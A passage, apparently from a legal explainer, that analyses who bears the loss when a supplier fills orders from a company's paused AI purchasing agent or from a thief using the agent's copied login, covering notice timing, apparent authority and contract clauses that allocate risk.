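| Agreed clause: notice counts on arrival, at 14:45 | The company pays | The company pays |
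| Agreed clause: notice counts once recorded, at 14:00 | Depends on whether the clause covers earlier orders | The supplier bears the loss |

The answers in the first two rows for the 14:10 order assume that a court would apply the rules on apparent authority, or similar rules, to an AI agent, which is likely but not certain.

It is also unclear when a supplier "knows" something that only its software has received. If the supplier's program downloaded a list showing the agent as paused and then accepted the order, a court could well find that the supplier ought to have known. A contract can remove the doubt by saying that receipt by the supplier's system counts as notice.

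The supplier has an even harder claim if the order came from a thief who copied the agent's login. It would have to show that something the company did led it to believe the order was authorized, or that the company had been careless. A company that knew about the theft at 14:00 and could have warned the supplier before the goods shipped is in a weaker position than one that found out the next day. Under the Restatement's rule on carelessness, liability depends on how the supplier changed its position, for example by paying for shipping or turning away another buyer.

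These rules give little help to a supplier that is holding stock but has received no order. If it turns away a buyer at 15:00 and loses the $120 it would have earned, it will probably bear that loss unless the company had agreed to pay for the hold. A supplier that often reserves goods for agents could ask for a clause making the company pay a fixed sum for each hour between a stop and the notice.
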